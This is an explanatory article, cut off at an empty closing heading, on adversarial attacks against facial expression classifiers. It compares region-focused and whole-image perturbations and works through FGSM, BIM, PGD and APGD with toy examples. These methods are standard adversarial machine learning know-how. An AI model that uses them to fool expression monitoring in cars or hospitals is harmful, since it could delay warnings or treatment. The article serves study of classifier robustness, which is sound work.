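# Adversarial perturbations of facial expression recognition: attacks on the eyes, nose and mouth compared with whole-image attacks

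## How expression classifiers work and what it means to fool one

Facial expression recognition (FER) automatically assigns a label, such as happiness or fear, to the expression in an image or video of a face. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes to make the classifier give a wrong label without changing which label is correct. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Some attacks can alter every pixel in the image, while others alter only the eyes, nose and mouth, where much of an expression shows.

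How much a wrong label matters depends on where the classifier is used. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, reviewed 167 studies and found uses in cars, hospitals, classrooms and market research. In a semi-autonomous car, a cabin camera can supply facial expression, head pose and body movement to a program that estimates whether the driver is ready to take back control, and a wrong label could delay a warning. In hospitals, researchers have tried to estimate pain from the faces of newborns, who cannot report it, and a wrong label could delay treatment. In either setting, a system that combines several cues may still reach the right result when one cue is wrong. Sometimes the person in the picture wants the classifier to fail, and Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022), in *Lie to Me*, built perturbations to protect people from software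 that reads their expressions without permission, for instance in front of a shop display.

### From photograph to label

Given a photograph of a woman smiling at her desk, a program called a face detector first finds her face and returns the coordinates of a rectangle around it. The next step locates facial landmarks, which are points with a fixed anatomical meaning, such as a mouth corner. The free software library dlib, described in *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), places 68 landmarks. The detector MTCNN returns five along with its rectangle, and many systems use only those five.

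The software uses the landmarks to rotate, shift and scale the picture so that the face sits upright in a standard position. It then crops the picture to the face and resizes it to a fixed square, commonly 112 × 112 or 224 × 224 pixels. At the larger size, with three colour values per pixel, the woman's face is a list of 150,528 numbers. Only face detection is essential, according to the survey *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018), but alignment can raise accuracy substantially. An early mistake carries through to the end, as Georgiou and colleagues point out, so an attacker has a reason to target the landmarks instead of the classifier.

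A neural network then turns the 150,528 numbers into features, a much shorter list of numbers that summarise what matters for the task. The network that Baia and colleagues attacked is an ordinary example. They started with MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network already trained to sort everyday images into 1,000 categories. They replaced its final layers with new ones for eight expressions, then trained and tested the result on 28,000 faces, 3,500 for each expression. The early layers of such a network respond to lines and colours, deeper layers respond to more complex shapes, and the last layers combine these into evidence for each label.

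The output is one score z per label. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with seven labels gives the smiling woman a score of 3 for happiness, 2 for surprise and 0 for each of the other five. Softmax turns these scores into 62% for happiness, 23% for surprise and 3% for each of the rest, and the system reports the label with the highest percentage, happiness. Now suppose a change to the pixels lowers the happiness score by 0.6 and raises the surprise score by the same amount. Surprise now leads by 46% to 37%, so the system reports surprise, though the smile may look exactly as it did before. An attacker only needs to make one wrong label score higher than the right one, even if the right one still scores well.

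### Labels, action units and datasets

The usual seven labels are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, and some datasets add contempt. The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, describes expressions in finer detail. It breaks an expression into action units, which are basic visible movements of the face, each with a number and a grade of intensity. Action unit 1 raises the inner brow and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The standard expression of happiness combines unit 12 with unit 6, which raises the cheeks.

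Some labels share many of their action units. Textbook surprise consists of raised inner and outer brows, raised upper eyelids and a dropped jaw (units 1, 2, 5 and 26). Textbook fear contains all four and adds lowered brows, tightened eyelids and stretched lips. Georgiou and colleagues say that classifiers struggle to separate fear from surprise even without an attack. An attacker would probably find it easier to make a classifier confuse these two than most other pairs.

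Researchers commonly use three collections of labelled faces. CK+, the extended Cohn-Kanade dataset, holds 593 video sequences of 123 people posing expressions in a laboratory. Each sequence runs from a neutral face to the peak of the expression. RAF-DB holds about 30,000 photographs from the internet. Around 40 people labelled each photograph, and an algorithm then filtered out the unreliable labels. Most research uses a subset of 15,339 pictures that carry a single label from the usual seven, according to *Faces or Models?* (2026). AffectNet is far larger. *AffectNet* (2017) describes a web search with 1,250 emotion-related keywords in six languages and reports collecting more than a million images, about half of them labelled by hand. In the version that Baia and colleagues used, happy and neutral faces made up about two thirds of the labelled images.

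The best classifier accuracies that Georgiou and colleagues collected are about 92.6% on RAF-DB and about 68% on AffectNet with seven labels. Two people who labelled the same AffectNet pictures agreed on only 60.7% of them. Counting the mistakes a classifier makes without any attack would exaggerate an attack's effect, so the attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong.

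Accuracy also drops when a classifier is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. One model in the review scored 92.21% on RAF-DB after training on it, but 76.16% after training on AffectNet instead. Some of the errors that seem to be caused by an attack may therefore come from the classifier's weakness on unfamiliar images, so careful researchers report accuracy on the clean images first.

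### An expression is not an emotion

The annotators of RAF-DB and AffectNet judged how a face looked without knowing what the person felt. The label "happiness" therefore describes an appearance, and a classifier trained on such labels can at best reproduce the annotators' judgement. The gap between label and feeling is even wider in CK+, because its expressions were posed. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that posed pictures can only test how observers respond to a face, because there was no emotion behind the pose to compare the response with.

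Psychologists dispute how closely facial expressions track feelings. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for the six basic emotions and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. They also found the link too weak to diagnose what someone feels, because people express the same emotion in different ways and a scowl often signals something other than an emotion. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, measured the strength of the link. Across studies that looked for the full predicted expression, the average effect size for the emotion and expression occurring together was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The intensities of the reported emotion and the expression correlated at 0.30.

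A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), accepts the figures but disputes the pessimistic interpretation, because an association of that size is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Newer evidence also supports this view. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos and found that facial movement predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, despite very large differences between individuals.

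Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychological theory, but it means that the expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in reported intensity (0.30 squared), which is weak evidence about one driver or one patient. The "correct" label that an adversarial attack overturns is a consensus about how a face looks, so a successful attack makes the classifier disagree with that consensus without hiding or revealing what the person feels.

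### Defining and measuring the perturbation

Let x be the list of pixel values, F the classifier and F(x) its label for the clean picture, which is correct. The attacker looks for a list of changes δ, one for each value, such that

x' = x + δ, F(x') ≠ F(x) and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The last condition limits the size of the change. Without it the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the smiling woman with a photograph of a frowning man. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p says which norm, or measure of size, applies. Four norms are common:

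- L0 counts the values that changed.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

Attacks can differ in how many pixels they change and by how much. For example, a grey image might have four pixels with brightness values of (120, 80, 200, 55) on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One attacker changes two of the pixels, while another changes all four by smaller amounts.

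| Change δ | Resulting picture | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | (123, 80, 196, 55) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | (122, 78, 202, 53) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

By L0 and L1 the first change is the smaller one. By L2 and L∞ it is the larger.

The same thing happens in a full-size image when one attack can change every pixel and another only part of the face. Suppose both change every value they can by the full amount ε. If the image has n values, the whole-image attack has an L2 size of ε√n. If the eyes, nose and mouth take up a quarter of the image, the region-focused attack has an L2 size of ε√(n/4), which is half as large. Under an equal L∞ limit, the region-focused attack therefore makes a smaller overall change. Under an equal L2 limit, it can change each pixel twice as much. A claim that one attack does better "for the same perturbation" means little unless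 the norm is known. Baia and colleagues use the term "unrestricted" for attacks with no such limit. These can change pixel values a great deal, as a photo filter does, as long as the result looks natural.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen label t, so that F(x') = t. With seven labels, six count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so their success rates are not comparable. Someone who wants a monitoring system to overlook distress needs a targeted attack that produces "neutral", since changing fear to anger would not help.

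Results depend just as heavily on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and may only be able to submit pictures and see the answers. Baia and colleagues worked this way, with a search that used whether the label had changed and how similar the new picture was to the old one. A black-box attacker can also compute the perturbation on their own model and hope that it also fools the target, a property called transferability. White-box results are close to a worst case for the classifier, but they are a poor guide to the risk for a system whose maker keeps its parameters secret.

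### Noise, occlusion and real changes of expression

An adversarial perturbation usually does much more harm than random noise of the same size because its changes are coordinated. Suppose that changing any one of the 150,528 values in the woman's picture by one step moves the happiness score up or down by one unit. If every value changes by one step in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 388 units, the square root of 150,528. If an attacker chooses every direction so that the effects add up, the score moves by the full 150,528 units. Real networks weight pixels unequally and respond nonlinearly, so the true gap is different.

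Occlusion means that something covers part of the face, such as a hand, a scarf or a pair of sunglasses. It is a common cause of error in ordinary photographs, and *Rethinking Occlusion in FER* (2025) introduced a dataset, Occlu-FER, to study it. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, ordinary occlusion is not computed to mislead a model, and it hides information from human observers too. An attacker can combine the two by printing a computed pattern on spectacle frames, which also cover part of the face.

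For attacks on the eyes and mouth, the hardest distinction to draw is between an attack and a real edit of the expression. Suppose someone uses software to turn down the corners of the woman's mouth until she looks sad. If the classifier now outputs "sadness", it is right. Yet F(x') ≠ F(x) still holds, and the edit may also stay within the limit on δ, because moving the corners of the mouth slightly changes few pixels. The formula alone can't distinguish this edit from a successful attack, so the definition must also require that the correct label has stayed the same, which only people looking at the altered face can establish.

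## Which parts of the face carry the expression

When a neutral face turns happy or frightened, the brows, eyelids and lips move while the ears and hairline stay almost still. A classifier that has learned to tell expressions apart should therefore depend heavily on a small part of the picture. Experiments on people and on classifiers mostly support this, but their results differ on how much the mouth matters compared with the eyes, and classifiers also use evidence from elsewhere in the picture.

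### Expressions that differ by a few movements

A textbook smile shows at the corners of the mouth and in the raised cheeks, which bunch the skin under the eyes. Anger combines lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips (action units 4, 5, 7 and 23). Disgust wrinkles the nose, lowers the corners of the lips and pulls down the lower lip (units 9, 15 and 16). Sadness raises the inner brows, draws them together and lowers the corners of the lips (units 1, 4 and 15).

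Fear adds only three movements to those of surprise, and in a face 112 pixels wide, each may shift an edge by only a few pixels. Anger shares three of its four movements with fear. Anger and disgust also look alike around the brows, because wrinkling the nose in disgust pulls the brows down.

Lu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *LDR-Net* that their classifier repeatedly confused sadness and disgust, which both lower the corners of the lips. It also labelled some faint smiles and mild surprise as neutral. A weak expression differs very little from a neutral face, so a classifier can make these errors without an attack.

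### What people need to see

Psychologists have long covered parts of faces to find out which parts people use to recognize emotions. *Diagnostic Features of Emotional Expressions Are Processed Preferentially* (2012) traces the idea to Hanawalt, who suggested in 1944 that the mouth is most informative for happiness and the eyes for fear. Bassili later compared the two halves of the face and, according to *Masked emotions* (2022), concluded that people use the lower half for happiness, surprise and disgust, the upper half for sadness and fear, and both equally for anger.

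A finer method, called Bubbles, shows a face through randomly placed holes. Smith, Schyns and colleagues applied it to the six basic expressions in *Transmitting and Decoding Facial Expressions* (2005). Schyns, Petro and Smith pooled those data with a later experiment in *Transmission of Facial Expressions of Emotion Co-Evolved with Their Efficient Decoding* (2009). The pooled data included 17 observers and 25,800 trials for each of seven labels, with photographs of ten people who each posed every expression.

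In each trial, a program separated a photograph into layers of detail, from fine lines such as wrinkles to broad patches of light and dark. It revealed parts of five of these layers through soft-edged holes at random places, and the observer chose a label for the recombined picture. The program adjusted the number of holes to keep accuracy at 75% for every expression. For each pixel, the researchers then divided the number of correct answers given while it was visible by the number of trials in which it was visible. A ratio reliably above 0.75 meant that seeing that pixel helped.

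Wegrzyn, Vogt and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the emotional face*, covered faces with 48 white tiles. A random tile disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, then chose one of seven labels for the expression. Each of the 94 participants did this 224 times. The part of the face under a tile scored highly if it was often uncovered in trials that ended early with the right answer. Some participants recognised an expression, most often happiness, after only one or two tiles had disappeared.

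| Expression | Textbook action units | What observers needed with Bubbles | Highest-scoring areas with tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6, 12 | Smiling mouth, eyes | Corners of the lips, parted lips |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Open mouth | Eyes and mouth |
| Fear | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 20, 26 | Wide-open eyes | Raised upper eyelids |
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | Frowning eyes, corners of the nose | Tightened eyelids |
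| Disgust | 9, 15, 16 | Wrinkles around the nose, mouth | Mouth, especially the raised lip |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15 | Eyebrows, corners of the mouth | Brows (a tendency only) |

The two methods agree well except on surprise, but both used few faces. Wegrzyn and colleagues used open-mouthed pictures of one woman and one man from an existing collection, and participants recognised the man's anger poorly. Fear and surprise were again the pair that people tended to confuse.

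Schyns and colleagues also built a program that compared each partly hidden picture with all 70 originals and chose the closest match. Its results showed which information the photographs contained, whether or not people used it. People relied less than the program did on the corners of the nose in happy faces, the mouth in angry faces and the frowning forehead in frightened ones. A neural network might likewise learn cues that people neglect. An attacker who altered those cues would be less likely to change the expression that people see.

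In both experiments, what people saw was chosen at random. In *Effects of diagnostic regions on facial emotion recognition* (Kim, Cho and Kim, 2022), 23 students chose for themselves by moving a small clear window over a blurred face, seeing only one feature at a time. They recognised surprise in 98% of trials and fear in 78%. The more they explored the region that earlier research had linked to an expression, the faster they identified it correctly.

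Studies that cover parts of the face with everyday objects tend to find that the mouth matters more. In *Impact of face masks and sunglasses on emotion recognition in South Koreans* (2022), masks impaired recognition more than sunglasses did, by an amount that depended on the expression. *Masked Face Emotion Recognition Based on Facial Landmarks and Deep Learning Approaches* (2023) cites findings that masks make happiness, sadness, disgust and anger harder to recognise, but not fear or neutral faces. That fits the table, since fear shows in the eyes. An experiment described in *Seeing emotions* (2025) fits less well, because the mouth gave critical cues for all eight expressions tested, including fear.

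The disagreement may arise partly because people also use the relation between features, such as between the eyes and mouth. *Masked emotions* describes happiness as the expression that people recognise most easily from a single feature, the smiling mouth. For other expressions, the importance of a region can depend on what else is visible, so a ranking from one experiment may not hold in another.

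### What classifiers need to see

Training a new classifier on one region of the face measures how much information that region holds. This test is easily confused with covering the region and giving the picture to an already trained classifier, which measures how much that classifier depends on the region. The second result can also include errors caused by the unfamiliar black patch.

The early results came from small collections of posed faces. *Face Expression Recognition and Analysis* (2012) cites tests by Pardàs and Bonafonte in which a classifier reached 78% accuracy with only the mouth visible and 50% with only the eyebrows. *Facial expression recognition based on local region specific features* (2016) divided the face into 29 regions around landmarks. A classifier using 13 of them, from the mouth, chin, eyes and brows, did better than one using all 29. Many of the discarded regions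 duplicated a region on the other side of the face.

Lian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in the Wild*, ran the most systematic comparison on ordinary photographs. They used dlib's 68 landmarks to cut out regions and trained a separate network on each region and each pair of regions. Their datasets were three collections of internet photographs, RAF-DB, FER+ and ExpW. The last row of the table gives the score for always guessing the most common label, calculated from their label counts.

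| What the classifier saw | FER+ | RAF-DB | ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 73.2% | 60.1% | 64.5% |
| Nose | 68.8% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| Eye and brow | 55.2% | 50.2% | 56.5% |
| Nose and mouth | 77.0% | 63.1% | 67.0% |
| Nose, eye and brow | 77.3% | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| Mouth, eye and brow | 81.6% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Whole face | 81.9% | 82.7% | 71.9% |
| Commonest label, no picture | 35.8% | 38.6% | 39.6% |

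The mouth was the best single region in all three datasets. On FER+, the mouth with an eye and brow did almost as well as the whole face. On RAF-DB, the same combination fell 15 percentage points short of the whole face, so the dataset greatly affects how concentrated the evidence appears.

The table probably understates how much of the expression the eyes carry, because the landmarks that Lian and colleagues list for the eye region, 18 to 22 and 37 to 42, cover only one eye and one brow. Padding the wide, narrow eye crops into squares, instead of trimming them, raised accuracy on RAF-DB from 40% to 50%. The researchers also chose the best of five training runs by its score on the test pictures, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

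Georgescu and Ionescu (2020), in *Teacher-Student Training and Triplet Loss for Facial Expression Recognition under Occlusion*, wanted to recognise the expressions of people wearing virtual-reality headsets, so they tested their network with the upper or lower half of each face blacked out. On FER+ it scored 84.8% on whole faces, 68.9% with only the lower half visible, and 48.3% with only the upper half visible.

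Networks with the same design that had been trained on half faces did much better, reaching 81.3% accuracy with only the lower half visible and 70.2% with only the upper half. Hiding the lower half had lowered the original network's accuracy by 36.5 points, and retraining recovered about 22 of those points. Much of the original loss therefore occurred because the network had not been trained on half-black pictures. The pattern was similar on AffectNet, where accuracy fell from 59.0% to 37.7% with the lower half visible and to 31.2% with the upper half. Retraining raised these figures to 49.2% and 43.2%.

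The scores before retraining matter more for an attack, because the attacker targets a finished classifier that has not been retrained. These scores suggest that such a classifier can rely on the mouth much more than it needs to, given the information in the picture.

Other experiments mostly find the mouth more important. *Facial Expressions Analysis Under Occlusions Based on Specificities of Facial Motion Propagation* (2019) reports that covering the bottom of the face markedly reduced recognition on CK+, while movement elsewhere largely made up for covered eyes. *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion* (2018), a survey, found no general agreement. In one study, covering the mouth and covering the eyes harmed recognition about equally on JAFFE, a set of posed photographs of Japanese women, but covering the mouth did more harm on the Cohn-Kanade pictures. In another study, covering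 the eyes did more harm.

Face masks reduce recognition performance less than blacking out half the face does. *Medical Face Masks and Emotion Recognition from the Body* (2023) reports that performance fell by about 3–4% when masks covered the mouth in close-up pictures of faces, and that masks made almost no difference when the whole body was in view. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Georgescu and Ionescu, because the models, pictures and measures of performance differ.

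Current classifiers withstand moderate covering of the image fairly well. *Rethinking Occlusion in FER* tested nine on RAF-DB images with artificial patches added. When the patches covered 10% of the image, the best model, ORSANet, fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. At 30%, ORSANet scored 84.0%, and each of the nine models had lost between 7 and 10 points. On RAF-DB photographs with real obstructions, such as hands and glasses, ORSANet scored 87.8%.

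How well a classifier tolerates ordinary patches is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks, though, because manipulating the mouth can add false evidence as well as remove real evidence.

### Models that look around the landmarks

Some recent designs direct the classifier to the parts of the face that move. In *An Innovative Neighbor Attention Mechanism Based on Coordinates*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) reasoned that small muscle movements at places such as the corners of the mouth make up an expression. They therefore combined the features of a general face network with those of a second network built around five landmarks: the pupils, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

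LDR-Net, the 2026 model by Lu and colleagues, goes further and uses patches centred on 98 facial landmarks, which a landmark detector locates. A network called IR50 turns the image into feature maps, and LDR-Net cuts a patch from these maps at each landmark and converts it into a short list of numbers. An attention mechanism then compares the lists, so a raised brow, for example, can count differently depending on what the mouth is doing. A second branch processes the whole face, and the model combines the two results using learned weights.

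LDR-Net scores 92.1% on RAF-DB and 67.1% on AffectNet with seven labels, close to the best results in the field. ORSANet, which also uses landmarks, scores 92.3% and 66.7%. IR50 alone scores 64.9% on AffectNet, so LDR-Net's additions raise the score by about two points there, as they do on obstructed RAF-DB faces.

Landmarks seem to help most when part of the face is hidden. Removing the module that combines landmarks with image features lowered ORSANet's score by only 0.3 points on ordinary RAF-DB pictures but by 2.4 points on obstructed ones. When the face is unobstructed, a good network can apparently find the informative places without landmarks.

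These models still use the whole picture. LDR-Net has a whole-face branch, and 33 of the landmarks in the usual 98-point scheme follow the outline of the face. Some classifiers use landmark positions instead of pixels, and researchers have considered them as a defence.

### Evidence from the rest of the picture

The 15-point gap on RAF-DB in the experiment by Lian and colleagues shows that a classifier can gain a lot from areas outside the mouth and one eye. Judging by its landmarks, their whole-face crop ran from the brows to the jaw, so the extra evidence probably came from the other eye, the cheeks and the jaw rather than from hair or background. Cheeks crease in a smile, so some of this evidence was part of the expression.

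A person's identity can also influence the label. When Wegrzyn and colleagues compared their photographs pixel by pixel, pictures of the same person resembled each other more than pictures of the same expression did, so a classifier has to learn to ignore that resemblance. IR50, which both LDR-Net and ORSANet use, was first trained on photographs of celebrities.

Lu and colleagues tested LDR-Net on 1,106 pictures of 12 drivers. It scored 99.1% when the pictures were divided at random, but the same driver could appear in both the training and the test pictures. When each test used a driver who was not in the training pictures, the average fell to 86.2%. Recognition of familiar faces may explain part of the 13-point difference, and part may reflect how differently people show the same expression. With only 12 drivers, the scores varied widely from one driver to the next.

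There is less evidence on the role of the face's surroundings. *Medical Face Masks and Emotion Recognition from the Body* shows that a model can use posture when it sees the whole body, but most expression classifiers receive a tight crop of the face. In *Rethinking Occlusion in FER*, a model trained on text descriptions as well as pictures came within half a point of ORSANet on Occlu-FER, where many pictures include gestures and scenery. The researchers suggest that the model used this context, but they did not test this by removing the scenery. They also describe image features as sensitive to skin tone, gender and background, but did not measure how much each contributes.

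Skin texture may also mislead a classifier. Lu and colleagues suggest it may be why LDR-Net labelled some neutral faces sad or disgusted. Pose seems to matter less. On RAF-DB faces turned or tilted by at least 45 degrees, LDR-Net scored 92.7%, slightly above its overall result.

The nose contributes less to expression recognition than the eyes or mouth. The 2018 survey found that covering it had little effect on accuracy for any of the six basic expressions. In the single-region tests it came last on RAF-DB and ExpW, though it scored higher than the eye and brow on FER+. However, wrinkles beside the nose help people recognise disgust and anger, so including the nose in an attack may make it more effective against those two expressions but add little for the rest.

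### The hypothesis for attacks

If a classifier takes most of its evidence from a small area, an attacker may need to change only that area. The idea can be put in terms of gradients. Let gᵢ be the amount by which a one-step increase in pixel value i raises a wrong label's score relative to the right one. For small changes, the wrong label gains about Σ gᵢδᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible gain is ε times the sum of |gᵢ| over the values that the attacker may change. The share of the whole-image effect that remains available inside a region is then

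R = Σ |gᵢ| inside the region / Σ |gᵢ| over the whole image.

Suppose the eyes, nose and mouth take up a quarter of the picture. If the classifier were equally sensitive everywhere, an attack confined to that quarter would keep 25% of the effect of a whole-image attack, so R would be 25%. If R were 60%, the confined attack could be enough to change the label on many pictures.

The experiments on covered faces make a high R plausible, but they do not measure it. Covering a mouth removes it completely, whereas an adversarial perturbation may shift each pixel by a few brightness steps. A classifier could depend on the mouth and still give the same output after such small changes there, or its output could change greatly after faint changes to a cheek it hardly uses. Actual attacks are therefore needed to test the hypothesis, which predicts that, at the same ε, changes confined to the eyes, nose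 and mouth will fool an expression classifier nearly as often as changes to the whole image, and more often than changes to an equally large area of forehead and cheek.

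## Attacks that may change every pixel

Judging an attack confined to the eyes, nose and mouth requires knowing what the same attacker could do with the whole image. The standard whole-image attacks are white-box attacks that use the same mathematics as training, but they adjust the image to increase the network's error instead of adjusting the network to reduce it.

### The gradient of the loss

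Training needs a single number for how wrong the classifier is. For a picture x with correct label y, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

J = −log p_y,

where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, about 0.7 when it is 50% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

The gradient g of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value. The entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as value i increases and all the others stay fixed, so an attack can increase the loss by raising the values whose entries are positive and lowering those whose entries are negative. Backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network, which takes little longer than classifying the image.

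Each wrong label contributes to g in proportion to the probability it already has. If the classifier gives a frightened face 60% for fear, 30% for surprise and 2% for each of the other labels, most of the gradient comes from surprise. An untargeted attack therefore tends to produce a confusion the classifier was already prone to.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and takes a single step:

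x' = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign is +1 for a positive gradient entry and −1 for a negative one, so every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The program then clips the result to the valid pixel range, 0 to 255. For a targeted attack, it computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A short derivation shows why the sign is the right choice. For a small change δ,

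J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The term gᵢδᵢ is then largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes it ε|gᵢ|. Since the pixel values do not compete for the budget, the attacker can have the maximum in every term at once, and the loss rises by

ε Σ |gᵢ|, summed over all pixel values.

To first order, no other change within the budget does better.

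If there are n entries with an average size of m, the sum is εmn. It grows with the number of values, while the largest single change stays at ε. In a picture with 150,528 values, changing each value by one brightness step can erase a 2-unit lead of fear over surprise, even if each change shifts the gap by only about 0.000013 units on average. Goodfellow and his co-authors showed this effect on GoogLeNet, a network that recognises everyday objects. Changes of about one brightness step per value were enough to alter its label.

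An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes rather than each one separately. The best change is δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which alters each value in proportion to its gradient. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this the Fast Gradient L2 method. The choice of budget matters for any comparison with region-focused attacks, because FGSM changes the background as much as the mouth, whereas an L2 attack on the whole image already puts most of its change where the classifier is most sensitive.

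### Surprise overtakes fear

A toy classifier with only two classes, fear and surprise, receives the four-pixel grey image from earlier. It gives fear, the correct class, a score of 2.0 and surprise a score of 1.6, which convert to probabilities of 60% and 40%. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 2 steps.

| Pixel | One step up: fear | One step up: surprise | Surprise relative to fear | Change made | New value | Gain for surprise |
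|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +2 | 122 | 0.20 |
| 80 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −2 | 78 | 0.10 |
| 200 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +2 | 202 | 0.04 |
| 55 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −2 | 53 | 0.16 |

Together, the four pixel changes gain 0.50, which is enough to close the gap of 0.40, although no single change is. The score for fear falls to 1.74, the score for surprise rises to 1.84, and the classifier outputs surprise by 52% to 48%. With ε = 1 the gain would be only 0.25, and the label would still be fear. Only two of the 16 ways of moving all four pixels up or down by 2 change the label, so random noise of the same size would fail seven times out of eight.

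The first-order formula predicts a 0.20 rise in the loss. The actual rise is 0.23, from 0.51 to 0.74, because the loss curve bends upwards even though the toy scores are linear.

The change in the table has an L2 size of 4. With an L2 budget of 4, an attacker could gain slightly more, 0.56, by moving the first pixel 2.9 steps and the third only 0.6.

### Many steps: BIM, PGD and APGD

A pixel always has the same effect in the toy classifier, but in a real network its effect depends on the other pixels. The gradient is therefore a reliable guide only near the image where the program computed it. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) mapped the pieces between a clean image and its FGSM version. The pieces were numerous and more densely packed than in random directions. This contradicts the explanation by Goodfellow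 and his co-authors, which treats the network as linear around each image, although their attack often works anyway.

One long step can therefore overshoot. The 2018 survey cites tests on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, in which the error rate caused by FGSM stayed at about 63–69% as the budget rose from 2 to 32.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes several short steps and computes a new gradient before each:

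xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(g(xₖ)))

α is the step size, and clipping keeps every value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Suppose ε is 2, α is 1 and a pixel starts at 120. Two steps up take it to 122. A third would take it to 123, but clipping returns it to 122. If the gradient changes sign after the first step, the second step takes the pixel back to 120, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

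Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point. The attack, which comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to the picture, within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Take a step of size α that raises the loss.
4. If the total change exceeds the budget, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest change that fits.
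5. Clip the values to between 0 and 255.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

The attacker can also run the whole procedure from several random starts and keep the most damaging result.

Projection depends on the norm. Suppose the total change to the four pixels has reached (3, 0, −4, 0). With an L∞ budget of 2, projection limits each entry separately, giving (2, 0, −2, 0). With an L2 budget of 4, it shrinks every entry by a fifth, because the change has an L2 size of 5, giving (2.4, 0, −3.2, 0). *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists both the random start and the projection as differences between PGD and BIM. With an L∞ budget, though, projection is the same operation as BIM's clipping, so the random start is the only difference.

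In PGD, the attacker must still choose the step size α. If it is too large, the attack jumps back and forth across the best point, and if it is too small, the rounds run out before the attack gets there. Auto-PGD (APGD) sets the step size automatically. It begins with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best picture so far. This reduces the risk that a poorly chosen α makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

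### Tests on expression classifiers

Few researchers have run these attacks on expression classifiers, and in June 2026 Georgiou and colleagues still listed adversarial robustness as future work.

*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the coordination of pixel changes matters more than their size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 brightness steps, added to RAF-DB faces, lowered the accuracy of three strong classifiers by less than 3 percentage points each. The APGD attack, with an L2 budget less than a tenth of the noise's L2 norm, lowered their accuracy from about 92% to between 16% and 34%.

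*SRED*, a study of emotion recognition for driver-assistance systems, used FGSM, BIM and PGD. In its most damaging case, the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on KDEF, a set of posed photographs, fell from 74.11% to 7.77%, so at least 89% of the originally correct predictions became wrong. Random guessing among seven labels would score about 14%, so the attack was steering the classifier away from the right answer rather than just making its predictions random. The researchers made the perturbations on a similarly trained model, so the result also shows how well such changes can transfer between models.

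In *Deep Learning for Robust Facial Expression Recognition*, Agustin, Purwidiantoro and Rahmadi (2024) used FGSM at ε = 0.01 to attack two classifiers trained on CK+, a MobileNetV2 with a clean accuracy of 96.95% and an ensemble of three networks with 88.32%. Both gave wrong labels on individual pictures, but the researchers reported no accuracy for the whole test set under attack, so the results don't show how often the attack works at this ε.

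### HEM_Net and the case for voting

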